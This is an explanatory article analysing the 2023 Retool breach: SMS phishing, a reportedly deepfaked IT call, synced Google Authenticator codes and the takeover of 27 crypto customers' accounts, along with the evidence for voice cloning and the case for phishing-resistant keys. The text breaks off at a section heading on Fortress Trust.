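# The Retool breach of August 2023: a reported voice deepfake, synced login codes and the Fortress Trust theft

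## How the attack went from a text message to 27 customer accounts

On August 27, 2023, attackers tricked an employee of Retool, a San Francisco software company, into giving up login details, first through a text message and then over the phone. They used that login to get into the accounts of 27 Retool customers, all in the cryptocurrency business. Fortress Trust, which holds crypto for its clients, lost $12 million to $15 million, according to an estimate its chief executive gave to Fortune (2023). The case became known mainly for Retool's claims that the caller had used AI to imitate a colleague's voice and that a new feature in Google's login-code app had made the damage far worse.

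Nearly everything known about how the attackers got in comes from a single blog post, which Retool published on Wednesday 13 September. Its writer was Snir Kodesh, Retool's head of engineering, according to TechTarget's *Developer platform Retool breached in vishing attack* ("vishing" is phishing by voice). When asked for more, Retool referred CoinDesk to the post and did not answer TechTarget before its article ran. CoinDesk's *Phishing Attack on Cloud Provider With Fortune 500 Clients* (2023) reported that its own sources had confirmed that phishing led to the theft at Fortress, but only Retool's account covers the steps in between. Retool was the victim, but it also had customers to reassure and a complaint to make about Google, which matters where its account is vague.

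### What Retool sells, and who could reach it

Retool sells a platform for building internal business tools, such as the screens a company's staff use to look up a customer, approve a refund or correct a record. Its customers, who include Amazon, DoorDash and Mercedes-Benz, can build these tools without advanced programming skills, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Feature Blamed for Retool Breach That Led to Cryptocurrency Firm Hacks*.

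A tool of this kind is only useful once it connects to live data. Retool's *Security practices* describes how a customer can link an app to the customer's own database. Retool's server passes each request to the database and supplies the credentials, so the app's user never needs them. This also means that anyone who can log in as one of the customer's users can do whatever the apps allow that user to do.

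Cloud customers use the platform on Retool's servers, where many companies share one system and software keeps their apps separate. On-premise customers, which Retool now calls "self-hosted", install it on infrastructure they control. Retool's *Introducing a self-hosted option for our Free and Startup plans* lists regulated industries such as finance and healthcare among those that need self-hosting.

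Retool's staff could access customers' cloud accounts because support work requires it. Retool explains that staff may need to enter a customer's account to diagnose a problem, and that it logs this access. Users locked out by a problem with their Google login can ask the support team to reset it, according to Retool's *Account Administration*. These are current help pages and may not match the rules of 2023. But the blog post confirms that Retool ran its customer support through an internal copy of its own product, and that someone logged in to that copy could change a customer's email address and reset a password.

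To reach the support system, the attackers had to pass the same three checks as staff. They had to connect through a VPN, a private network closed to the open internet. They then had to pass single sign-on, which gives access to many work systems with one login and was run at Retool by the identity company Okta. The last check was another login step with its own code.

### The text message and the fake portal

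The attackers began with phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* defines this as luring a person to a fake login service and tricking them into revealing information that lets the attacker impersonate them to the real one. Phishing usually happens by email, but these attackers sent text messages to several Retool employees.

Retool reproduced one of the texts with the names removed. The sender greeted the employee by name, posed as a colleague, and wrote that the employee's payroll record was "out of sync" and needed fixing for open enrollment, the period in which US employees choose their health insurance. The employee could reply or follow a link. Retool had recently announced that it was moving its logins to Okta, so an unfamiliar login page would have looked less strange than usual. It is less certain whether the attackers knew about the move. Retool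 wrote only that the timing coincided, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *Looking Back on a Successful Social Engineering Attack* (2025), a review by an industry body, treats the timing as deliberate. The review also mistakenly refers to phishing "emails" rather than texts.

The attackers used an old trick, starting the link with Retool's name and Okta's domain, as a genuine link would. But the last part of the address before the first single slash determines which site a browser opens, and the attackers had put a domain there that belonged to neither company.

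Almost everyone ignored the text, but one employee logged in to the fake portal, which also contained a form for multi-factor authentication (MFA). NIST defines MFA as a login that requires more than one of three types of proof: something you know, something you have and something you are. A password is the first type, and for the second, Retool relied heavily on one-time passwords (OTPs), short codes that an app on the employee's phone computes from a stored secret and the current time. The real site holds the same secret, computes the code the same way and checks that the two match.

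A matching code shows that the person logging in either has the phone or has just got the code from the person who does. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states that one-time passwords are not phishing-resistant. An attacker who collects a code on a fake page only has to enter it on the real one before it expires.

Up to this point the attackers had names, phone numbers and some knowledge of Retool's routines. Now they presumably had the employee's password and one code as well, though Retool never listed what the employee typed. A news article excerpted on Slashdot had to make the same guess, and called the disclosure poorly written.

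### One more code, and a device of their own

The attacker then phoned the employee, claiming to be from the IT team and speaking in what Retool described as a deepfake of a real employee's voice. The caller knew the office floor plan, coworkers' names and the company's internal processes. The employee grew more suspicious as the call went on but still gave the caller one additional code.

Retool wrote that the caller claimed to work in IT, but its post did not state the deceived employee's job. A common mistake is to attribute the caller's claimed role to the employee. SC Media, summarising another outlet's report, described the compromised Okta account as belonging to "an IT employee".

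Retool did not explain why the attackers needed a second code when they had just collected one. Most likely the first had already been used or had expired, since an OTP works only once or for a matter of seconds. Okta may well have asked for a new one before accepting a change to the account's security settings. This is an inference, but it fits the attackers' next step, registering their own device on the employee's Okta account.

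Adding their own device to the employee's Okta account helped the attackers more than any other step. NIST distinguishes short-term secrets, which are useful to an attacker only for a limited time, from long-term ones, which let an attacker impersonate the user until someone resets them manually. The code from the phone call was short-term, but the attackers used it to add a device that could produce valid Okta codes without any further help from the employee. The Cloud Security Alliance focused much of its criticism on this step, writing that no control prevented the attackers from adding the device and that Retool should have required its IT staff to approve any such addition. That criticism looks fair based on Retool's own account, because an approval step would have left the attackers with only a password and a used code, however convincing the call had been.

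### From Okta to Google to the support system

With a working Okta login, the attackers opened a session in the employee's Google work account. Single sign-on was working as designed, since connected services let a user in once Okta has confirmed who they are.

The Google account held more than mail and documents. The employee kept login codes in Google Authenticator and had switched on cloud sync, a feature Google had added that April, which copies the secrets behind the codes to the user's Google account. So the attackers now had the employee's codes for other systems too, and Retool used such codes for Google, for Okta, for the VPN and for its internal copies of its own product. (The order matters, and press accounts sometimes reversed it. In TechRadar's *Top business software development platform Retool breached, blames Google Authenticator*, the attackers get into Authenticator first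 and "ultimately" Okta. Retool described the opposite: Okta led to Google, and Google led to the codes.)

The attackers now had everything they needed to pass the support system's three checks. They used synced codes to get onto the VPN, the Okta session to pass single sign-on, and another synced code to pass the final check. Retool noted that a Google session alone would not have been enough. It did not say whether the VPN or the final check also required a password, but if either did, the attackers had that too.

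The attackers logged in as a valid user at every stage rather than breaking software, and Retool described no flaw in its code or Okta's. The employee's login must therefore have had access to the support system, unless the attackers used another way in that Retool did not mention. The Cloud Security Alliance refers to the employee's "admin account". Retool did not use that term, but the privileges it described are roughly equivalent.

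### The 27 takeovers

Inside the support system, the attackers took over customer accounts. Retool said they did this by changing users' email addresses and resetting their passwords. A password reset normally goes to the email address on file, so an attacker who first replaces that address receives the reset and chooses the new password, locking out the real user.

The attackers took over the accounts of 27 cloud customers, all of them in crypto. Reports that say "most" were in crypto are wrong. They may have misread Retool's statement, in the same post, that the "vast majority" of its crypto customers ran the software on-premise. The attack did not affect those on-premise customers. Retool also serves retailers, carmakers and broadcasters, so the fact that every victim was in crypto means that the attackers picked their targets. They had broken in to look for companies whose internal tools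 might move cryptocurrency.

Retool wrote even less about what the attacker did with the accounts, saying that the attacker "poked around some of the Retool apps". That mild phrase is its only description of whatever happened at Fortress Trust.

### The response

After learning of the attack, Retool ended every employee's logged-in sessions, in Okta, Google and elsewhere, which also logged out the attackers. It locked the affected accounts and restored their original email addresses, which reversed all 27 takeovers. It notified the 27 customers on 29 August, two days after the attack. SecurityWeek reported that Retool had detected the intrusion quickly, but Retool's post does not give the time of detection, how the attackers were detected or how long they had access.

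Retool's list of measures also does not mention removing devices the attackers had registered or changing secrets they may have copied. Ending a session does neither, so Retool must have dealt with both, or the attackers could have logged straight back in. Retool wrote that important internal actions now need human approval, reasoning that an attacker can talk an employee into doing anything that employee has the power to do.

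Retool published its account on 13 September, fifteen days after the private notices. By then it was working with law enforcement and an outside forensics firm, which it did not name. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. SecurityWeek saw similarities to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for text-message phishing and targeting crypto firms, and two years later the Cloud Security Alliance was still reporting the group's involvement as only suspected.

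### Why on-premise customers were untouched

No on-premise customer lost control of an account. The attackers used Retool's support system, which acted on accounts in Retool's cloud. On-premise customers keep their apps and stored data on their own infrastructure, usually behind their own VPN, so the support system could not change anything there. Retool called this a "zero trust" design, in which the on-premise version does not trust the cloud version and loads nothing from it.

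Retool went further and wrote that the on-premise version "makes no contact" with its cloud, which is too strong a description of the product today. Its current guide to the outside connections of self-hosted copies lists a licence check at least once a day, a connection whenever a customer invites a new user, and regular usage reports that include users' email addresses. The customer's copy opens these connections itself, and as the guide describes them, none would let Retool's support staff change an existing user's email address or password. The on-premise version therefore still has the protection that mattered in August 2023.

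Since most of Retool's crypto customers had chosen to run the software themselves, the 27 came from the minority that had not.

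## Was the caller's voice a deepfake, and did it matter?

Retool's only evidence for the deepfake is one clause, which says the caller "deepfaked our employee's actual voice". A voice deepfake is speech that AI generates or converts to sound like a particular real person. If Retool was right, a cloned voice helped attackers get into a company's systems as early as 2023; otherwise, the call was a skilled but ordinary phone scam.

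### What the employee may have heard

An employee who reports that a caller sounded just like a colleague may have heard a cloned voice used live, cloned clips prepared in advance, or a human impostor who happened to sound like the colleague. These can be hard to tell apart on the phone.

Voice-cloning software takes a recording of someone speaking, extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, and uses them to produce new speech, often from text the user types. It doesn't need much recorded speech. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two recorded answers each, using the commercial service ElevenLabs. The same service, which cost as little as $5 a month, produced the fake Joe Biden call that told Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. The man who made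 the audio received $150.

Typed speech works well for prepared clips such as voicemails, because the sender can redo them until they sound right and the recipient can't interrupt with a question. Goldman (2025) reported that in 2025 someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, sent AI-generated voicemails to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

Faking a voice is harder in a live conversation than in a recording. If the attacker types each reply for software to read aloud, the other person hears a pause before every answer. Voice conversion, in which the attacker talks normally and software changes the sound of the voice almost immediately, is more practical. The attacker still has to supply the words and know what the impersonated colleague would know.

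Retool described a conversation long enough for the employee to grow suspicious, with a caller who could talk about the office and the people in it. Prepared clips alone are unlikely to explain that. A live voice clone or a human impostor could, as could a mixture, such as a cloned greeting followed by an ordinary voice on a poor line.

### What supports Retool's claim

Retool published no recording of the call, no forensic finding about it and no account of how it concluded that the voice was a deepfake. It also didn't say how well the employee knew the colleague's voice or where the attackers might have found a sample of it. No later statement from Retool or its investigators appears to have provided this information. On Retool's own forum, a user quoted the deepfake sentence in a thread titled *Retool Hacked August 27, 2023*. A reply thanked the user for sharing "our blog post" but gave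 no further detail about the deepfake claim.

The most likely basis for the claim is that the employee recognised the voice and the colleague denied having called. That would be decent evidence of impersonation, but it wouldn't show whether the voice was an AI clone or a human mimic. A forensics firm might have been able to tell, since software can detect traces of AI generation that people miss, but it would have needed a recording, and few people record calls from their own IT department.

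Later retellings add no independent evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records the breach as Incident 567, *Deepfake Voice Exploit Compromises Retool's Cloud Services*. The entry uses the word "reportedly" and lists the AI system's developer as unknown. Its only source is PCMag's article *Hacker Deepfakes Employee's Voice in Phone Call to Breach IT Company* (2023), which took its description of the call from Retool's post.

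Some accounts of the breach don't say the caller's voice was a deepfake. The extract of Ars Technica's report in Slashdot's *How Google Authenticator Made One Company's Network Breach Much, Much Worse* (2023) describes a caller who claimed to be from IT and knew the office, but it doesn't mention a cloned voice. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the call simply as vishing and mentions deepfakes only in its general lessons. Neither explains the omission, so it is weak evidence that the writers doubted Retool's claim. No named expert seems to have publicly disputed it.

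The timing also made the claim easier to believe. In the week of Retool's post, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on deepfakes. Paganini, writing for the website Security Affairs, gave its title as *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*. SecurityWeek mentioned the advisory's warnings about business email fraud and cryptocurrency scams in the same article as the breach. The advisory made a cloned colleague's voice sound like a known danger, but a general warning is not evidence about this call.

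A live clone is therefore plausible but unproven. The safest wording is that Retool reported a deepfake.

### The LastPass attempt

A failed attack on LastPass, a password manager company, left much better evidence. In April 2024 one of its employees received calls, texts and at least one voicemail over WhatsApp from someone posing as the chief executive, Karim Toubba. Kosak (2024) reported in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* that the voicemail contained a deepfake. The messages came from outside the company's normal channels and pressed for urgent action. The employee ignored them and alerted the security team.

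The attacker had left a voice message, so Toubba could listen to it himself. He told IT Brew (*How LastPass preps for the next audio deepfaker*, 2025) that it sounded only "faintly" like him and that the employee could also tell it was fake. Retool has never described anyone checking its caller's voice this way.

LastPass's director of threat intelligence, Alex Cox, thought the sample could have come from one of Toubba's public talks. Chief executives often speak in public, but the person whose voice Retool's attackers supposedly copied worked in IT and probably had fewer recordings online. The attackers could still have got a sample, perhaps from a voicemail greeting or by phoning the colleague first, but Retool did not mention this extra step.

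The requests also differed in how believable they were. A salesperson at LastPass had little reason to expect an urgent WhatsApp message from the chief executive. At Retool, the call seemed to follow up on a login the employee had just made.

### Whether listeners can tell

Experiments give some idea of whether the employee could have spotted a clone. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person spoke in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person, and 11% for clips of two people paired for their similar voices.

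That last number counts somewhat against a human impostor who happened to sound like the colleague, since people seldom confuse two similar voices when they hear them back to back. But Retool's employee could compare the caller only with a memory of the colleague's voice. The employee also had reason to expect a call from IT, and expectation makes a voice easier to mistake, especially over the phone.

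Another 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them cloned, and correctly identified 61% of the clones as AI-generated, when guessing would get 50%. Listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each, and 50 British listeners judged the clones human 58% of the time, against 62% for real recordings, a difference small enough to be chance. In a repeat with 50 listeners and a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%.

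These results don't apply directly to a phone call in August 2023. The clips were recordings, and Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from both the real and the cloned ones. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. A more familiar voice is presumably harder to fake, and researchers writing for The Conversation judged that fooling a loved one would probably take a much larger voice sample than fooling a stranger. A colleague's voice falls between the two in familiarity. The technology had also improved by 2025. In three earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues reviewed, which used less advanced clones, listeners were right 70% to 80% of the time.

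But participants in these experiments only had to listen. Barrington and colleagues point out that people on real calls pay less attention to the voice and may be easier to fool. Training may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners any better at identifying them.

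Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, which may be their most relevant finding for Retool. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, so the researchers suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Retool's employee grew more suspicious as the call went on, which fits that pattern but would equally fit a human impostor who was running out of good answers. Live voice conversion might also lack some of the cues that expose a fake, because the pauses and intonation come from a real person.

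### Whether the voice made the difference

The attackers stole the first login details before the call, so the caller's voice played no part in that theft, whether or not it was cloned. The remaining question is whether they needed a colleague's voice to get the additional code that let them register their own device.

The attackers had many advantages besides the voice. Their text message had already offered help with the login ("I can double check on my end if it went through"), so the employee had reason to expect a follow-up call. The caller then supported the story with inside knowledge, which most people would take as proof that the caller was a colleague.

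PCMag suggested that the attacker might already have partly infiltrated Retool before calling. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations for what the caller knew. Retool observed that more and more personal information is available online, and the attackers had texted several employees, any of whom might have revealed something in a reply. Photographs of an office can also show much of its layout.

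A scam call described in text/plain's *Attack Technique* (2026) shows how much such knowledge matters. The blogger got a call about a supposed American Express transaction, in a robotic voice much like the company's own automated system. The voice was plausible, but the call was not, because the caller had neither a name nor a card number and the blogger had not been using that card. Retool's caller had the kind of detail this caller lacked.

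The best argument that the voice mattered is that the employee gave up the code despite growing suspicious. People may put aside doubts about an odd request because they recognise the person asking and feel awkward about challenging a colleague. Without the familiar voice, the employee might have hung up. But Retool did not say what caused the suspicion. The clone may have been decisive if the request seemed wrong and the voice reassured the employee, but if the voice itself seemed wrong, the caller succeeded in spite of it.

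So the voice may have made the difference for this employee, but it's much harder to argue that attackers in general need a voice clone to get a login code over the phone.

### Phone phishing since the breach

Phone phishing has grown since 2023. The security company CrowdStrike counted two cases in January 2024 and 93 that December, according to IT Brew. The count includes all phone phishing, so it doesn't show how often callers use AI.

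Many of the later attacks look like Retool's without the deepfake. In May 2025 callers posing as employees rang a luxury retailer's IT help desk and asked it to reset passwords and change the phone used for login codes. They controlled three accounts within about three hours, according to Vectra AI's *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook*, which draws on an FBI affidavit. These callers fooled IT staff instead of impersonating them as Retool's caller did, but they also wanted control over login codes.

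In 2026 the fake IT call became a standard way to attack single sign-on. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarises a Google report on a group that rings people on their personal phones about a "mandatory security upgrade" and sends them to a fake login page. The caller knows the person's name and employer, and the number on the screen matches the real help desk's. Google traced about $10.7 million in bitcoin to the group over four months. In *From a Fake IT Ticket to Scattered Spider* (July 2026), the security firm Bridewell described a similar call about an invented IT ticket. The call led to a fake Okta page, which the target's security software blocked.

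Another campaign surfaced in November 2026. Callers directed staff to "legal" web addresses that showed a copy of their employer's login page, according to ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026). An extortion group named Inception claimed AMD, Cigna and PepsiCo among its victims, though none of the companies it named had confirmed a breach.

The callers in these descriptions rely on a pretext, some knowledge of the target and a convincing login page. None of these requires a cloned voice, and the descriptions contain no proof that one was used. This weakens the case that cloning was essential at Retool, although a clone may still help attackers who can succeed without it.

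When people suspect voice cloning, the evidence is often as thin as in the Retool case. After Qantas lost data on almost six million customers in 2025, experts told Information Age it was "highly plausible" that an AI voice had fooled call-centre staff in Manila. Media reports conflicted, and the airline would not confirm it. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) presents voice cloning as part of the recent rise in phone phishing, but a general warning from a bank doesn't show how common cloning is.

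### Who was behind the call

The suspicion that Scattered Spider attacked Retool rests on similar methods. In 2022 the group used text messages to phish its way into Twilio, a company that handles messages and calls for other businesses, and then attacked at least 163 of Twilio's customers. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that, according to prosecutors, the group was mainly after cryptocurrency. Retool's attackers also began with texts, went through a supplier and picked out crypto firms.

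But criminals copy each other and share tools. Bridewell found more than 100 web domains connected to the fake Okta page in its case, and concluded that several loosely affiliated groups probably used the same phishing kit. Even with that evidence, it pointed only to Scattered Spider "or a closely affiliated actor". The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Okta linked the Inception leak site to callers previously associated with another group, ShinyHunters, but that the site's operators remained unconfirmed. Retool has released far less evidence for outsiders to examine.

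Court cases have not settled the matter. Tyler Buchanan, a senior member of Scattered Spider, pleaded guilty in April 2026 over text-message phishing in the summer of 2022, a year before the Retool breach, according to Krebs on Security's collected coverage, *Scattered Spider*. In November a US court sentenced him to six years in prison for conspiring to hack at least a dozen companies and steal more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, named Coinbase, Twilio, Mailchimp, LastPass and MGM Resorts, but not Retool, as victims in the wider case against Buchanan and four others.

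The dates fit better in the US case against Thalha Jubair, another member. Prosecutors allege that he and others took part in 120 intrusions affecting 47 US organisations between May 2022 and September 2025, according to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). The headline refers to a British trial, in which Jubair admitted a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. No public evidence connects him to the Retool breach.

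## Did syncing codes to Google turn several factors into one?

The attackers got one code from the phone call. According to Retool, they got the rest through Google Authenticator, which had copied the employee's login codes to a Google account that the attackers could now open. Retool concluded that Google had reduced Retool's multi-factor authentication to a single factor. Whether that is right depends partly on what the app copies.

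### How the app computes a code

*TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) sets out the standard behind the login codes. When a user sets up an account, the website creates a random secret, usually 20 bytes long, and displays it as a QR code. The phone scans the QR code and stores the secret, so both the website and the phone have a copy and never need to send it again.

To produce a code, the app counts the full 30-second steps that have passed since the start of 1970. In the standard's test example, 59 seconds have passed, so the count is 1. One second later it would be 2.

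The app then puts the secret and the count through a function called HMAC-SHA-1, which scrambles them into 20 bytes that look random. Anyone with the same secret and count gets the same 20 bytes, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret from them. The app selects four of the bytes, drops the first bit and reads the rest as a number. *HOTP Algorithm* (M'Raihi, 2005) had already defined this procedure with a counter instead of a clock. A programming example from the software vendor Chilkat uses the standard's test secret (the digits 1 to 9 and 0, written out twice) and a count of 1, and gets the number 1,094,287,082. The last six digits, 287082, are the code.

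Because a code can arrive late, M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that the website also accept the code from the previous time step, so each code works for about a minute at most. The website must refuse a code it has already accepted.

Someone who learns one code can therefore log in at most once, and only if they are quick, because the code doesn't help them guess the next one. But anyone who copies the secret can compute every future code, on any device, until the website replaces the secret, so the security company Sophos urges people not to photograph their setup QR codes. Retool's employee read out a code, but the secrets themselves were stored in the Google account.

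### What Google changed in April 2023

Google Authenticator used to keep the secrets that generate its login codes only on the phone, so a user who lost the phone could no longer log in to any account that relied on the app. On 24 April 2023, Google (2023) announced that the app could now save "one-time codes" (strictly, these secrets) to the user's Google account and restore them on another device.

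Within days, two security researchers, Tommy Mysk and Talal Haj Bakry, warned people not to turn the feature on, as Crouse (2023) reported in *Google's 2FA App Update Lacks End-to-End Encryption, Researchers Find*. The pair, known together as Mysk, had set up a test account with a secret they knew and looked at what the app sent to Google. The connection was encrypted, but the secret inside it was readable, so the feature lacked end-to-end encryption, in which only the user's own devices can decrypt the data. Users also couldn't add their own passphrase, although Google's Chrome browser offered that option for synced browsing data.

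Christiaan Brand, a Google product manager, replied that the feature struck "the right balance for most users" and that Google planned to offer end-to-end encryption "down the line", according to Help Net Security's *Google Authenticator updated, finally allows syncing of 2FA codes*.

Much of this dispute was about what Google, or someone with access to its servers, could read. Retool's attackers didn't need that access because they logged in as the employee, and Google gives the synced secrets to anyone who logs in to the account. End-to-end encryption would have stopped them only if it had required something they lacked, such as a separate passphrase. Four months before the breach, Help Net Security had warned that an intruder in someone's Google account could connect a new device, sync the codes to it and see which usernames they belonged to, and would then need only the passwords.

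### Retool's argument

Retool based its argument on the route the attackers took. An Okta login gave access to the Google account, which held the secrets used to generate the codes, and those codes protected the VPN and the support system. Anyone who took over the Okta account could therefore get past every other check. Retool added that several factors had become one "silently (to administrators)".

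Retool also accused Google of "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer users towards a choice they might not otherwise make. According to Retool, the app saved codes to the cloud by default for anyone who followed its suggested setup. It had no clearly labelled way to turn syncing off, only an option to unlink the Google account, and a company's administrator could not disable syncing for everyone.

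Some evidence supports the complaint about the design. Readers who commented on Sophos's article disagreed about whether the app had asked their permission, and several couldn't find how to stop it syncing. The option they needed was called "Use Authenticator without an account", which doesn't mention syncing. Google still describes that option on its help page as using the app "without these protections".

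Google was clearly steering people towards syncing, which is easier to defend for private users, who are probably more likely to lose a phone than to attract a skilled attacker. Retool's staff could reset the passwords of crypto firms, so the company had good reason to want its own way to turn syncing off.

### How the attackers got into Google

Retool, not Google, chose to have its employees sign in to their Google accounts through Okta. Many companies do this because it lets them manage all their logins in one place. But it also meant an employee's Google account could be no safer than their Okta login.

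Retool also did not explain how the attackers got past any OTP check on the Google account. The company wrote that it used OTPs for Google as well as for Okta. If Google required its own code, the attackers needed that code before they could reach the synced secrets, which were inside the account. The device they had registered with Okta would not have helped, since it produced codes only for Okta.

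Google may not have asked for a second factor. When a company uses an outside login service, its Google settings determine whether Google also requires one, according to HDE One's *Access Control Impact of Mandatory Two Factor Authentication Setup in Google Workspace*. That page describes the rules in August 2026, and those of 2023 may have differed. But if Retool's settings skipped Google's own check, the company's remark about using OTPs for Google may have referred only to the code that Okta requested at login. The other obvious possibility is that the employee gave away another code that Retool didn't mention.

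If Google did not ask for a separate login check, Retool's own settings were part of the problem. Such a check, using a security key for example, could have kept the attackers away from the synced secrets even after they took over the Okta account. Google has since begun to require a second login step for people who administer a company's Google accounts, including at some companies that use outside single sign-on, according to Google's *About 2SV enforcement for admins*. That requirement wouldn't necessarily have covered Retool's employee.

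### One factor or one point of failure

The attackers got past multi-factor authentication at Okta before syncing was involved, presumably by getting both a password and codes from the employee, so "single-factor" is not quite the right description.

Syncing meant that the later checks were no longer independent. A correct VPN code had been good evidence that the person logging in had the employee's phone, but after syncing it could equally come from anyone who had got into the employee's Google account, which Okta opened. An attacker who controlled the Okta account could therefore get past the VPN, single sign-on and the final code to reach the support system, unless one of them also asked for a separate password. "Single point of failure" would have been more accurate than "single factor", and it is still a serious complaint.

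Retool's wording would be literally true if the employee had also saved passwords in the Google account. *I finally switched from Google Authenticator to Ente Auth* (Wate, 2026) warns about this combination because one stolen account then supplies both the password and the code. Retool did not say where the employee kept passwords.

Retool also called syncing "a novel attack vector", which is hard to accept. Help Net Security pointed out at the time that Authy and Microsoft Authenticator already offered encrypted cloud backup when Google added syncing. Retool noted that people on the forum Hacker News had called Google's feature insecure. The new part was that an update had added syncing to an app Retool's staff already used.

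### What the attackers could have done without syncing

Without the synced secrets, the attackers would still have had the employee's Okta and Google accounts, including work email. But they would have needed at least two more codes from the employee, one for the VPN and one for the support system's final check, and would have had to use each within about a minute. The employee was already suspicious and could have refused either request.

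Slashdot readers argued about how much that would have mattered. One was fairly confident that the attackers could have opened a page for enrolling a new authenticator and talked the same employee through the required steps. Another replied that security depends on making attacks laborious, and that syncing had made this one easy.

The attackers had already enrolled their own device at Okta without help from syncing. It is not publicly known whether the VPN and the support system would have let them do the same. But the employee was growing suspicious, so the attackers probably could not have kept asking for codes indefinitely. Syncing probably made the breach much more likely to succeed, but they might have managed without it.

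### Who should have closed the gap

The Cloud Security Alliance, in its 2025 review, partly blamed Retool for not examining Google Authenticator closely enough. It argued that Retool could have prevented the breach by noticing the April update and making sure employees turned syncing off. Retool had time to notice, since Google had announced the feature publicly and the technology press had covered Mysk's warning. But there was no central switch, so Retool would have had to rely on every employee to follow the instruction. Even with syncing off, the attackers would still have held the Okta account.

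The review's other criticisms are stronger. It argued that Retool should have received an alert when an unknown device appeared on the employee's account, and another when that account began changing customer data. It also said Retool had given the account too much power over that data. The first alert would have been especially useful, because the attackers registered the device before they reached Google, the VPN or any customer.

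Google replied in a statement to SecurityWeek that users could choose whether to sync their codes or keep them on the phone. It called OTPs a "legacy" technology and recommended moving to passkeys, which resist phishing. The statement was accurate, but it did not address Retool's complaint that the employee, not the employer, made that choice. Google had been more positive about codes in April, when it called them "an important part of internet security today".

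### Why a security key would have defeated the request

A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When the user registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the device along with the site's address. The device signs the challenge only if the address matches the one it registered with, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

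The fake Okta portal's address would not have matched, so the attackers would have collected only a password. Phoning the employee would not have helped either, because there would have been no code to read out.

Google's experience provides some evidence that security keys prevent account takeovers. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a confirmed account takeover since the company began requiring the keys in early 2017. The claim came from Google and covers only about a year and a half, but a company of that size is a constant target for phishing.

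Security keys protect an account only if the account refuses weaker methods. If the login page still accepts an OTP as a backup, a caller can ask for one. Google lets its business customers require a security key rather than accept any second step, and tells them that keys are the strongest method. (The same guidance calls Google Authenticator a good alternative, which fits poorly with the description "legacy".) At Retool, Okta would have had to require a key both to log in and to add a new device.

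Retool recommended security keys in its post but did not say that it had adopted them. Besides requiring human approval for important internal actions, it planned to let customers build approval steps into their own Retool apps. If changing a customer's email address had required a second person's approval, controlling one employee's account would not have been enough to do it. Retool acknowledged that a deepfake might still fool the person who gives the approval.

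### Syncing and passkeys in 2026

Google Authenticator still lacks end-to-end encryption more than three and a half years after Brand's promise. Wate reported on 28 November 2026 that Google keeps the keys that decrypt the synced secrets, and that anyone who gets into a user's Google account gets all the codes. Rival apps such as Ente Auth require a separate password to decrypt synced secrets.

Google says on its help page that it encrypts codes in transit and in storage, which keeps them safe from "any potential bad actors". Encryption protects the codes from someone who intercepts the data or steals a disk, but not from someone who logs in as the user. Google recommends syncing to ensure that only the owner can access the codes. The crypto exchange Bybit gives its customers the opposite advice in *How to Turn Off Account Synchronization of Google Authenticator*, last updated in November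 2025.

Companies still don't seem to have the switch Retool asked for. Google lists dozens of services that an administrator can turn on or off individually, including Google Maps, Blogger and Chrome's syncing, but not Authenticator. Google's *Manage access to services that aren't controlled individually* explains that administrators can also turn off all unlisted services together, but it doesn't mention Authenticator. Even if that setting does stop Authenticator from syncing, a company would have to give up every other unlisted service to use it.

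Passkeys, which Google recommended to Retool, use the same kind of cryptography as security keys. They are usually stored on a phone or computer, and many people sync them through an account with Google, Apple or a password manager. A passkey would have protected Retool's employee just as a security key would have.

Syncing passkeys can still make them all depend on one account. An attacker who took over that account could copy the passkeys to a new device and use them, as Retool's attackers used the synced codes, unless copying also required something the attacker lacked, such as a PIN or a device the owner already used.

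A company can avoid the problem by keeping passkeys on hardware. Google (2024) described how users can create a passkey on a security key and protect it with a PIN. By default, Google's business accounts also still required a password alongside the passkey, so a copied passkey would not open the Google account by itself. But the attackers got into Retool through Okta, so Google's strictest settings would have helped only if Google had applied them after the Okta login.

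## How a breach at Retool became a loss at Fortress Trust

Of the 27 Retool customers whose accounts the attackers took over, only Fortress Trust has publicly admitted to losing money. Fortress was a custodian that held cryptocurrency and cash for financial technology firms and their users. Nevada licensed it as a trust company in May 2022, according to the Nevada Financial Institutions Division's *Petition for Appointment of Receiver, Temporary Injunction, and Other Permanent Relief* (2025). In *Fortress CEO says hackers stole up to $15 million, mostly in Bitcoin*, Weiss (2023) quoted the chief executive, Scott Purcell, as saying that the theft affected four of the company's 225,000 customers and took a small part of the "billions" Fortress held.

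### How a portal could move money

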